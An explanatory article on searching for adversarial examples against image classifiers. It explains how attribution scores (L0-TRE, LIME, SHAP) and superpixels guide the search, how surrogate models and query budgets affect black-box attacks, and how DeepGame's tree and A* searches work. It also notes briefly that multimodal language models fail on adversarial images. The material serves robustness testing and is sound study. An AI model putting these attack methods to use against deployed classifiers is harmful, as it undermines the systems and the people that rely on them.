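# Saliency maps and attribution scores as guides in the search for adversarial examples

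## What is being searched for, and why does the search need a guide?

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "lion" and "race car" for photographs or the numbers 0 to 9 for scanned digits. The most accurate image classifiers are neural networks, and they are prone to such errors. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) describes a traffic-sign network that correctly labels one sign "go right or straight" but labels it "go left or straight" after a slight change to the image.

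Attackers look for adversarial examples to cause errors, and developers look for them to learn how fragile a system is. An image can be changed in far too many ways to try them all. One family of methods therefore divides the image into a few groups of pixels and uses a guide to choose which group to alter first. Some guides are importance scores calculated from the classifier, and others are segments of the image drawn without reference to it.

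### Measuring a small change

A handwritten 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Each number is an input dimension. In a colour photograph, each pixel contributes three input dimensions, one per colour channel, so the counts of changed pixels and changed dimensions can differ by a factor of three. Given the input x, which for the handwritten 4 is the list of 784 numbers, the classifier N returns a confidence N(x, c) for each class c. Its answer, N(x), is the class with the highest confidence.

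Wu and colleagues call an input x′ adversarial for x if it lies within a chosen distance d of x and N(x′) ≠ N(x). A targeted search looks for a particular wrong class, such as 9 for the image of the 4, while an untargeted search accepts any wrong class. The definition compares the outputs of the classifier N for x and x′ and does not use the true label. It therefore guarantees an error only if N classified x correctly and d is small enough that the altered image still shows a 4. With a larger d, the search could turn the 4 into a different digit.

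Three distances are in common use. L0 counts the changed dimensions. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest single change. Suppose one alteration of the 4 changes five pixels by 0.5 each, and another changes all 784 pixels by 0.04 each.

| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pixels, 0.5 each | 5 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels, 0.04 each | 784 | 1.12 | 0.04 |

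The two are equally large by L2. A limit of ten changed dimensions would admit only the first, and a limit of 0.05 on the largest change would admit only the second. (The alteration of the traffic sign had an L2 distance of 0.88.) An input's maximum safe radius is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The distance to any adversarial example a search finds is an upper limit on this radius, since a nearer one may exist.

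The usual score for a search method is its attack success rate, the share of tested inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the search. This rate depends on whether the tested inputs include those the classifier already got wrong before the search. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which evaluates attacks that limit the summed size of all changes, reports that three defended models correctly classified 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of 10,000 test images before any attack. If every error counted as a success, a search that changed nothing would score 12.9%, 18.3% and 9.9% on these models.

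### How robust image classifiers are now

Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds adversarial examples to the training data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models with such defences by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but uses a lower figure for the ranking if another evaluation has found one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacks may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. An undefended model on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of the unchanged photographs correctly and 0.0% under attack. The best defended model scores 93.68% on unchanged photographs and 73.71% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leader's scores are 75.22% and 42.66%.

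ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger photographs, and its usual limit is tighter, 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the model with the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet has an accuracy of 78.80% on unchanged images and 62.12% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% and 62.3% for Swin-L, a network of the same basic design, on a sample of 1,000 images. The attack's success rate again depends on the denominator. AutoAttack changed the answer on 174 of the 797 images that Swin-L had classified correctly, a success rate of 21.8%. Counting all errors across the 1,000 images would raise it to 37.7%.

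Such scores are upper bounds, because a better attack can only lower them. The leading ImageNet model ranks first because of an add-on from *MeanSparse* (2024), which reports a rise from 59.56% to 62.12%. On CIFAR-10, the same add-on first appeared to raise the best model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced it to 73.10%, below the score of the model without it. The ImageNet gain therefore deserves some doubt, because the result in Bunzel's table is based on AutoAttack alone. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better, and that robustness comes with lower accuracy on unchanged images. Across 30 defended ImageNet models, that accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of undefended networks with matching architectures.

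Undefended models remain fragile even when they are much larger than these classifiers. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, finds that language models with image input fall to near-zero performance on adversarial images unless they have some defence. Adversarial examples almost certainly exist for a model of this kind, but the effort needed to find one varies, as does the minimum number of dimensions that must change.

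### What the searcher can see

How much computation the search takes depends first on the searcher's access to the model. In a white-box search, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the confidence in a class changes with each input dimension. One backward pass through the network yields all 784 rates for the image of the 4.

In a black-box search, the searcher sees only the model's answers. Sending one input and receiving its answer counts as one query. Estimating the same 784 rates by nudging one pixel at a time takes 784 queries, plus one for the unaltered image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes more than 150,000. These counts assume that the answer includes confidences. If the model returns only the winning label, most small nudges produce no visible change. In a grey-box search, the searcher also has partial information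 about the model, such as its architecture or a map of importance scores.

The experiment by Reznik and colleagues shows roughly how many queries a black-box search can need. They were looking for images on which two robust classifiers disagree rather than for adversarial examples, but they used only the classifiers' outputs. In each of up to 500 rounds, their evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidate images, scored them by the classifiers' confidences and shifted its proposals towards the better ones. Each run therefore sent up to 11,000 images to each classifier. The team had already shrunk the problem by having the algorithm adjust 130 numbers fed to an image generator instead of the image's 150,528 dimensions.

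A searcher without access to the target's gradients can also attack a surrogate, a model the searcher owns, and hope that the same altered images fool the target. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a 2021 defence, *Stable Neural ODE*, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack already combines white-box and black-box attacks, as the leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench*, explains. Adding adversarial examples computed on a surrogate, the model on which the defence's developers had built it, exposed errors that the direct attacks had missed and cut the score to 64.20%.

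"Black box" and "surrogate" each have a second meaning in the literature on explaining models. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, use "black box" for any model whose inner logic is opaque to people, even if its weights are available, and "surrogate" for a simpler model that mimics another in order to explain it. Below, both words have the meanings used in work on attacks.

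### Counting the choices

Return to the image of the 4, and suppose that the searcher may change five pixels. The number of ways to choose five pixels out of 784 is

784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 2.4 trillion.

At a thousand queries a second, trying each set of pixels once would take 77 years, and that covers only one way of altering each set. If every chosen pixel can become either black or white, each set has 32 versions.

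If the choice is confined to a group of 78 pixels, a tenth of the image, there are about 21 million ways to choose five of them. At the same thousand queries a second, trying them all would take under six hours. A group here is one of the sets into which a method divides the input dimensions, with each dimension in exactly one set. Wu and colleagues call such a set a feature, a word that other authors use for a single input dimension.

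This smaller search can fail on an image that has many adversarial examples. If the searcher divides the image into ten groups of roughly this size and tries every set of five pixels within each group in turn, the total is about 211 million sets, or fewer than one in 11,000 of the original 2.4 trillion. The search never tries a set that contains pixels from more than one group.

Having fewer choices does not by itself make a search faster. Suppose that one five-pixel set in a million fools the classifier, and that these sets are spread evenly over the image. Drawing sets at random from the whole image then takes about a million queries on average to find one. Drawing only from the group of 78 pixels also takes about a million, because the group has fewer sets to try and proportionally fewer that work. The group helps only if sets that fool the classifier are more common inside it than in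 the whole image. If they are ten times as common, the average falls to about 100,000 queries, but if they are ten times rarer, it rises to about ten million. A guide is therefore a guess about where a model's errors lie, and a fair test compares the guided search with one that picks groups of the same size at random.

An L∞ limit lets the searcher change every pixel a little, so the difficulty is instead in choosing a direction for each. With two directions per pixel, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, a number with 237 digits. Groups can help here too if the searcher moves all the pixels in a group together, since ten groups leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. All the leaderboard scores above are for L∞ limits, so they don't directly measure how well the same models withstand changes to five pixels.

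### Guides from the model and guides from the image

The first kind of guide uses attribution scores, which measure how much each input dimension or region contributed to one output of a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution method as one that distributes the credit or blame for a prediction among the parts of the input. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which requires white-box access. Others, including LIME and SHAP, can estimate them from a model's outputs on altered inputs, so they also work in a black-box search but require extra queries. A comparison of guides should count those queries.

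Scores from different methods often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two searchers using different methods on the same image and model may therefore begin in different places. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is the change in a prediction that results from intervening on a part of the input. A searcher needs to know the causal effect, but most attribution methods measure it only under further assumptions, so a region can score highly and still be hard to exploit.

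The second kind of guide uses the image alone. A program can cut a picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similarly coloured pixels, without querying the classifier. These patches follow edges and surfaces, and they stay the same whichever model is under attack. The software of Wu and colleagues accepts both kinds of guide. It has a "saliency-guided" option, which they class as grey-box, and a black-box "feature-guided" option, which relies on SIFT, an older technique for finding distinctive points in an image.

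Papers use the word "saliency" in two senses. A saliency map is a set of attribution scores laid out over an image; Bodria and colleagues define it as a map of each pixel's contribution to a prediction. The map depends on the model, so a different classifier would give a different map of the same picture. Visual salience is how strongly part of an image stands out to a viewer, regardless of how any classifier uses it. In the image of the 4, the white strokes stand out and the black gap between the two upper arms does not. Yet ink in that gap would turn the 4 into a 9, so a classifier's confidence in "4" may depend heavily on the gap being empty, and a saliency map could give the gap some of the highest scores in the image. A program that detects visual salience would miss it. Computing a saliency map also requires access to the target model or a surrogate for it, whereas estimating visual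 salience requires only the picture.

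## How do importance scores become groups of input dimensions?

Methods that combine scores with groups either score first or group first. DeepGame, Wu and colleagues' software, scores every pixel in an image, ranks the pixels and divides the ranking into groups. LIME, a widely used method for explaining classifiers, divides the image into superpixels and then scores each one. Both get their scores by altering the image and recording how the classifier's confidence changes, and the kind of alteration strongly affects which pixels score highly.

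### Changing one pixel at a time

DeepGame adapts its scores from L0-TRE, an earlier tool from largely the same team. L0-TRE estimates how many pixels of an image must change before a classifier gives a different answer. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, score a pixel by the largest fall in confidence that a change to this pixel alone can cause. If the classifier N puts the input x in class c, the score of pixel i is

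sᵢ = N(x, c) − min N(x′, c),

where the minimum runs over all inputs x′ that match x everywhere except possibly at pixel i. The score is never negative, because leaving the pixel alone causes a fall of zero.

L0-TRE looks for the classifier's minimum confidence by trying different values for each pixel. With the step of 0.25 that Ruan and colleagues use, it tries four. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.90 and the four values of one pixel bring it to 0.88, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.49. The pixel's score is then 0.90 − 0.49 = 0.41. Some value between the four might lower the confidence further, so the largest possible fall is at least 0.41.

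Scoring an MNIST digit takes four altered copies for each of its 784 pixels, or 3,136 in total. Ruan and colleagues count this as "a single DNN query" because a graphics processor can evaluate all the copies in one batch, but it is 3,136 queries if each input is counted separately. The same procedure on a photograph with 150,528 input dimensions would take about 600,000 queries. L0-TRE can also score pairs of pixels. The digit has 306,936 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which brings the total to about 4.9 million queries. These queries also serve as a direct search, since any of the altered copies may turn out to be an adversarial example.

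A large fall in confidence does not always change the classifier's answer. Suppose there are three classes, and changing one pixel lowers the confidence in the right class from 0.90 to 0.40, leaving 0.30 for each of the other two. The classifier still answers correctly. Changing a different pixel instead lowers the confidence only to 0.45, but raises one wrong class to 0.50, so the classifier chooses that class. The first pixel has the higher score because confidence falls by 0.50 rather than 0.45, but only changing the second produces an adversarial example.

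Scores for single pixels also leave out the effects of changing pixels together. Ruan and colleagues plotted their scores as saliency maps for several ImageNet networks on the same photograph. The map for AlexNet had a large bright area where small changes could cause an error. The map for VGG-16, a deeper network, had no area that stood out, but VGG-16 also had adversarial examples. Its estimated maximum safe radius was 15 pixels, compared with 2 for AlexNet.

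### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs fewer queries because it scores regions instead of pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe how it works on images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, 50 by default.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
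3. Record the classifier's confidence in the original class for every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original image.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the confidence from which superpixels are visible. The coefficient of a superpixel is its score, and every pixel inside it receives that score.

In symbols, let yⱼ be the confidence for copy j and wⱼ the copy's weight, and let zⱼₖ be 1 if superpixel k is visible in copy j and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the coefficients a₀, a₁, …, a₅₀ that minimise

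Σⱼ wⱼ (yⱼ − a₀ − Σₖ aₖzⱼₖ)² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|.

The first term is the weighted error of the linear model. The second is the LASSO penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero so that the explanation includes only a few regions. This makes the explanation easier to read, but it can mislead someone searching for adversarial examples. The penalty may give a superpixel with a small effect a score of zero, and several such effects together may be enough to fool the classifier. The scores are also estimates, since 50 superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ different sets, more than a quadrillion, and LIME tries 1,000 of them.

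Greying out parts of an image can also distort their importance scores. In one photograph from Agarwal and Nguyen, greying out part of a freight car lowered the confidence in "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391, while greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop is more likely an erratic response to a kind of image the classifier never saw in training than evidence that the background matters more than the car. Grey also doesn't always hide an object. Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the birds in 1,000 photographs, and a classifier still named the species correctly in 13.3% of them from the silhouette. When a second network filled the gap with plausible background instead, the figure fell to 8.9%.

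The size of the change matters at least as much to a searcher. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, one of 50 superpixels covers about a thousand pixels, and LIME replaces them all. A searcher under an L∞ limit of 4/255 can shift each colour value by less than 2% of its range. The LIME score therefore measures the effect of a change the searcher is not allowed to make, and a region with a high score may matter much less when its colours shift only slightly.

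### SHAP

SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Here the players are regions of the image or single input dimensions, and the payoff v(S) is the classifier's confidence when only the players in the set S are present. A player's score is the confidence it adds when it joins the players already present, averaged over all the orders in which the players could be added.

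Take an image with two regions, A and B. The classifier's confidence is 0.1 with neither region present, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the confidence from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. Adding A second raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.55. B adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the total rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness.

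With d regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all the sets that leave out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. An exact calculation needs the confidence for all 2ᵈ sets: 1,024 queries for ten regions, and more than a quadrillion for fifty. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets. Like LIME it fits a weighted linear model, but it uses weights for which the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

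The two-region image shows how much the weights matter. The LIME-style fit below gives the intact image a weight of 1, an image with one region hidden a weight of 1/2, and an image with both hidden a weight of 1/4. It has no penalty term.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one region of the intact image | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LIME-style weighted fit | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.25 |

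All three rank A first, but their scores differ when regions duplicate each other. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 whenever at least one of the two regions is present and 0.1 when neither is. Hiding either region alone changes nothing, so both score zero by the first method, while each has a Shapley value of 0.4. L0-TRE's single-pixel scores have the same weakness as the first method because they also start from the intact image and change one thing at a time.

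SHAP has a different weak point, the meaning of "absent". A classifier needs a number for every pixel, so an absent pixel must take some replacement value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three conventions. The first uses a fixed reference, such as an all-black image. The second averages over replacements from a reference distribution, such as the training images. The third averages only over replacements that are plausible given the pixels still present. The second and third agree only if the input dimensions are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels almost never are.

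With a black reference, SHAP gives every black pixel in the handwritten 4 from MNIST a Shapley value of exactly zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. These pixels include the gap between the two upper arms, which separates a 4 from a 9. L0-TRE can give the pixels in the gap high scores because it also tries lighter values there. A searcher who used the SHAP scores to rule out unimportant pixels would therefore miss some of the best places to attack.

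### Cutting a ranking into groups

Wu and colleagues require their groups to form a partition, so that each input dimension belongs to exactly one group. If P₀ is the set of all dimensions and P₁, …, Pₘ are the groups, then

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ = P₀, and Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

LIME's superpixels meet both conditions. Agarwal and Nguyen also describe a method whose patches do not, because they overlap. It slides a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels across the image three pixels at a time. The definition sets no other requirements, so a group may be large or small, and its pixels may lie far apart.

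DeepGame computes a score for each pixel, sorts the pixels from most to least influential and divides the list into groups, ten in the published examples. In one example, a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, group 1 holds the pixels with the greatest effect on the classifier's output and group 10 those with the least. Wu and colleagues observe that the most influential groups resemble the ship's silhouette.

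An image of 4 × 4 pixels is small enough to follow by hand. Number the pixels 1 to 16, row by row, and suppose that L0-TRE gives them these scores:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Row 2 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Row 3 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Row 4 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The ranking begins with pixel 6 (0.41), pixel 11 (0.37), pixel 7 (0.33) and pixel 10 (0.28). Cutting it into four equal parts gives:

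| Group | Pixels | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 11, 7, 10 | 0.28–0.41 |
| 2 | 14, 12, 15, 5 | 0.08–0.15 |
| 3 | 9, 8, 2, 3 | 0.04–0.07 |
| 4 | 13, 1, 4, 16 | 0.00–0.03 |

Group 1 is the square in the middle of the image. Group 4 consists of the four corners, which are grouped only because their scores are low. A program that looks for connected patches would not put them together. The cuts between groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Pixels 5 (0.08) and 9 (0.07) are in different groups, although their scores are closer than those of pixels 5 and 14, which share a group.

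*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) describes a compromise used by other methods, which compute a score for each pixel and then average the scores over superpixels. The groups are then connected patches, and the scores still come from the model.

LIME and SHAP scores can be negative, so ranking them also requires choosing whether to sort by signed score or by absolute value. A negative score means that the region's presence lowers the model's confidence in the class. Sorting by signed score puts such a region last, while sorting by absolute value may put it first. Sorting by absolute value often suits an attacker better, because a region that already counts against the correct class is a promising place to add more evidence against it.

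### Four ways to use the scores

A searcher can use the pixels' scores as a partition, a mask, an order or a set of sampling weights. To compare these four uses on the 4 × 4 image, suppose that the searcher may change two pixels and that each pixel has only one possible new value, which gives 120 pairs to choose from. Suppose also that only one pair, pixels 6 and 16, fools the classifier. Changing pixel 16 has no effect unless pixel 6 has also changed.

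With a **partition**, the search can change pixels in all four groups. DeepGame runs its search as a game in which each move picks a group and then a change inside it, so it can change pixel 6 in group 1 and then pixel 16 in group 4. The groups influence which changes the search tries early, but it can still reach all 120 pairs of pixels. Wu and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a photograph divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels, but a search confined to one group needs three changes in the sky or on the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass.

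With a **mask**, the searcher changes only pixels in the highest-scoring group. Only 6 of the 120 pairs lie inside group 1, so the search is 20 times smaller, but it can never find the pair of pixels 6 and 16. A failed search with a mask therefore doesn't rule out adversarial examples that change the excluded pixels. In Wu and colleagues' example, a searcher who may change at most four pixels and looks only at the grass finds nothing, though changing two pixels elsewhere would be enough.

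The searcher starts with the highest scores and works down. If the search eventually tries every pair, the order affects only how long it takes. L0-TRE takes a shortcut on its first pass. It changes the top-ranked pixel, then the top two together, then the top three, until the classifier's answer changes, and then undoes any unnecessary changes. On the small image it would test {6}, {6, 11}, {6, 11, 7} and so on. It would add pixel 16 only at the very end, if the answer had not already changed. L0-TRE can make up for this by scoring all pairs on a second pass and all triples on a third, but the amount of computation rises steeply. Ruan and colleagues stopped at pairs for the full-size digits and at triples for digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

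The searcher can use the scores as sampling weights, drawing pixels at random with better odds for those with higher scores. If the odds are strictly proportional to the scores, pixel 16 is never drawn, and the weights act as a mask. Adding a small constant to every score gives every pixel some chance. With 0.01 added, a random draw of two different pixels produces the pair 6 and 16 about once in 555 draws, compared with once in 120 when all pixels have equal odds. Since this is the pair that works, the weights make the search more than four times slower. They would have made it nine times faster if the working pair had been the top two pixels, 6 and 11, which come up together about once in 13 draws.

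Of the four, only a mask and sampling weights that fall to zero exclude some adversarial examples however long the search runs. A partition or a complete order delays some candidates. This difference can matter less on real images, because few searches finish. When Wu and colleagues compared DeepGame with its rivals, they stopped each tool after ten minutes, so a search would miss a candidate due in the eleventh minute just as it would miss one excluded by a mask.

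### What "grey-box" means here

Wu and colleagues label their score-based groups "grey-box", which is odd because the scores come from L0-TRE, a method the same paper lists as black-box. The black-box listing fits L0-TRE's procedure, which sends altered images to the classifier, reads the confidences and takes the differences between them, without using gradients or weights. Ruan and colleagues also argue for gradient-free methods because an attacker may have no access to gradients.

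"Grey-box" probably means that the groups depend on the particular network, whereas SIFT's groups depend only on the image. It does not mean that the method uses the network's internals. A black-box searcher who receives confidences can compute DeepGame's groups if the query budget is large enough.

Bodria and colleagues list LIME and SHAP as model-agnostic, meaning they work with any type of model. However, some SHAP methods rely on the model's internals, such as GradientSHAP, which uses gradients.

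Boubekki and colleagues' method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels, comes closer to a literal grey box. It runs the image through the network and collects the activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute. It stretches each layer's activations to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a long list of numbers, and then clusters pixels with similar lists. This requires access to the network's interior but no gradients. The groups reflect what the network has learned. In one example, the network had learned ten classes, none of them human. When the method clustered a photograph of a person next to a car into five groups using the deeper layers, it grouped the person with the wheels, while two programs that use only the image gave parts of the person separate patches.

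| Method | What the searcher must see | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | Weights | One backward pass |
| Neuro-Activated Superpixels | Activations | One forward pass, then clustering |
| L0-TRE, single pixels | Confidences | 3,136 queries for an MNIST digit |
| LIME | Confidences | 1,000 queries by default |
| SHAP, exact | Confidences | 2ᵈ queries for d regions |

A classifier that returns only its winning label is harder to attack with any of the methods in the lower half of the table. Ruan and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who can only ask the network for a classification, but their score is the difference between two confidences. With labels alone, nearly all 784 pixels of the handwritten 4 would score zero. The attacker would then have to compute the scores on a surrogate model or take the groups from the image itself.

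## How does a search move through the groups?

After dividing an image into ten groups, a searcher must still decide which group to try, which pixel in it to change, and when to abandon one series of changes for another. Wu and colleagues treat these decisions as a game for two players, which DeepGame can play using either Monte Carlo tree search or A*, both standard algorithms. Grouping matters a good deal in Monte Carlo tree search but very little in A*, which produced DeepGame's results in the published comparison with other tools.

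### The two-player game

Player I picks a group P. Player II picks one input dimension in P and moves it up or down by a fixed step τ, stopping at 0 or 1 if the step would overshoot. The altered image then returns to Player I. In symbols, one turn takes the current image xₜ to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ± τeᵢ, with i in P,

where eᵢ is 1 in dimension i and 0 everywhere else. Play ends as soon as the classifier's answer changes (to the chosen class, in a targeted search) or the image lies farther than d from the original. The score is the distance between the last image and the original.

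In the 4 × 4 example above, Player I might open with group 1 and Player II might change pixel 6, which is not enough to fool the classifier. If Player I then picks group 4 and Player II changes pixel 16, the game ends with an L0 score of 2.

Here both players want the lowest score, so a single searcher making each choice in two stages would play the same way. Wu and colleagues keep the players separate because they also study a competitive version, in which Player I tries to steer Player II away from adversarial examples.

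With perfect cooperation, the score is the distance to the nearest adversarial example that steps of size τ can reach, though a nearer one may lie between the steps. Setting τ = 1 makes every altered pixel fully black or fully white, while τ = 0.25 allows intermediate greys but takes four turns to change a black pixel to white.

No program can work out perfect play on a real image. The handwritten 4 has 784 × 2 = 1,568 possible moves at every turn, one up and one down for each pixel, although a downward step on a black pixel changes nothing. Five turns allow about 9.5 quadrillion sequences of moves, roughly 120 times the number of different images they produce, because the same five changes can be made in 120 orders. Wu and colleagues estimate that the full game has roughly 1,000²⁰ positions for small images such as MNIST digits and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

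### Monte Carlo tree search

Many game-playing programs use a hand-written formula to judge an unfinished game. Monte Carlo tree search suits games for which nobody has a good formula. *Minibal* (2026) explains that the search plays random games to the end and uses their outcomes to decide which moves to examine further.

DeepGame builds a tree with the original image at the root. Below the root are the groups, and below each group are the images that one change inside it can produce. Every node stores its number of visits n, the sum r of the scores of all games played through it, and the best image found so far at or below it. Each round has four steps:

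1. **Selection.** Start at the root and keep choosing a child until reaching a node that has none.
2. **Expansion.** Add all the children of this node to the tree.
3. **Random play.** From each new child, make random moves until the game ends.
4. **Back-propagation.** At every node from the child up to the root, add the game's score to r and 1 to n. Update the best image if the new one is nearer to the original.

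Selection has to balance groups that have done well against groups that the search has hardly tried. DeepGame gives each child the weight

d·n/r + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to its parent. Since r/n is the average score, the first term is the distance limit divided by the average distance at which games through this child ended. It is large when the games ended close to the original image. The second term is large when the child has had few visits.

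Suppose that d = 10 and the root has had ten visits, four through group A and six through group B:

| Group | n | r | Average distance | d·n/r | √(2 ln N / n) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3.333 | 1.073 | 4.406 |
| B | 6 | 42 | 7 | 1.429 | 0.876 | 2.305 |

*Data Classification with Dynamically Growing and Shrinking Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the usual rule, which is to choose the child with the highest value, here group A. DeepGame instead draws a child at random with probability proportional to its weight, so it chooses A with probability 4.406 / (4.406 + 2.305), or about 66%, and B otherwise.

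If it chooses A and the next game ends at a distance of 8, A then has five visits and a summed distance of 20. Its average rises from 3 to 4, its weight falls to 3.48, and its chance of selection drops to about 60%. In practice, visit counts grow faster because DeepGame plays a game from every child it adds.

On the handwritten 4, the random games flip arbitrary pixels until the classifier errs or the image passes the distance limit, so most end much farther from the original than necessary. Their averages are useful for comparing groups, but the search's answer is the best single image found so far. This answer never gets worse, so the searcher can stop at any point. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping after a set number of rounds in a row without improvement. For one MNIST image of a 4, with groups based on scores, DeepGame found an adversarial example after a few rounds, each of which typically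 takes minutes. Its L2 distance was 2.84, almost the same as switching eight pixels between black and white.

*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies this kind of search to a program that checks a neural network by splitting the problem into smaller ones. The search directs the program to the subproblems most likely to contain an error.

### What grouping buys

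Dividing the 1,568 moves into ten groups of about 157 keeps every move available and helps the search by pooling evidence. Every random game played through a group adds to the group's totals, whichever pixel it started with, so a result for one pixel affects how often the search tries the other pixels in that group.

Without groups, the root of the tree for the handwritten 4 would have 1,568 children. The search would play one random game from each before favouring any of them, and would then have a single noisy result per move. With ten groups, the first round takes ten games. A later round that expands one of the groups plays about 157 more, which all count towards that group's average. If the results vary independently, averaging 157 games reduces the noise of a single result by a factor of about 12.5.

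However, a group's average can hide a good move among poor ones. Suppose again that d = 10. In group C, games that start with one particular move end at a distance of 4, and an adversarial example at a distance of 2 lies further down this branch. Games that start with any of the other 156 moves run to the limit. In group D, every game ends at 8. After one game per move, C's average is 9.96 and D's is 8, so the search returns to D more often even though the nearest adversarial example is reached through C. Pooling works well only when the moves in a group have similar effects.

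The weight formula doesn't include attribution scores, so the search doesn't initially favor group 1, which holds the highest-scoring pixels, over group 10. It uses the scores only to group the pixels, and uses random games to find which groups are worth revisiting. A guide that ranks the groups in the wrong order therefore does little harm, as long as the pixels in each group behave alike.

An earlier version of the game did use the guide's ratings from the start. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) describe SafeCV, a tool whose random games favour the parts of the image rated highest. They note that the search can also learn which parts matter from random starting preferences, but more slowly.

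DeepGame's random selection also limits how much the search can benefit from earlier results. Suppose that games through one of ten groups end at an average distance of 3 and that games through the other nine always reach the limit of 10. After many visits, the second term of the weight becomes small, leaving a weight of about 3.33 for the good group and 1 for each of the others. The search then chooses the good group only 27% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose uniformly at random. The usual rule of taking the highest value would choose that group on nearly every visit.

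### A* search with an estimate that is too high

A* plays no random games. It keeps a list of the altered images it has reached, and gives each image x the value

f(x) = distance from the original + estimated distance still to go.

The search takes the image with the lowest value from a list, applies each possible single change to it separately, and adds the resulting images to the list. The search ends when the image it takes is an adversarial example.

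Wu and colleagues base the estimate on the classifier's margin, the gap between its confidence in its answer and its confidence in the runner-up. They divide the margin by the fastest rate at which it could shrink. That rate comes from Lipschitz constants, which cap how much the confidence in a class can change per unit of distance. If the margin is 0.8 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit, the nearest error is at least 0.4 away. An admissible estimate, one that never exceeds the true remaining distance, lets A* find the nearest adversarial example that the steps can reach, given enough time.

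Enough time means a long time, because these estimates tend to be small. The table compares two images from the list, assuming the same maximum rate of 2 per unit for both. The last column shows the estimate multiplied by ten.

| Image | Distance so far | Margin | f, admissible | f, estimate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, one pixel changed | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Q, three pixels changed | 3 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 4 |

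With the admissible estimate, A* expands P first, although Q is much closer to an error. It would also expand all the other images with one changed pixel before Q, since none of them could have a value above 1.5. Applying every move to these 1,568 images produces about 2.5 million more. With the larger estimate, A* expands Q first.

Wu and colleagues multiply the estimate by a constant in this way when any adversarial example will do. The estimate may then be too high, so A* can miss the nearest one. If an adversarial example lies one change beyond P, at a distance of 2, the search may never find it because it has already reached another through Q, at a distance of 4, and stopped.

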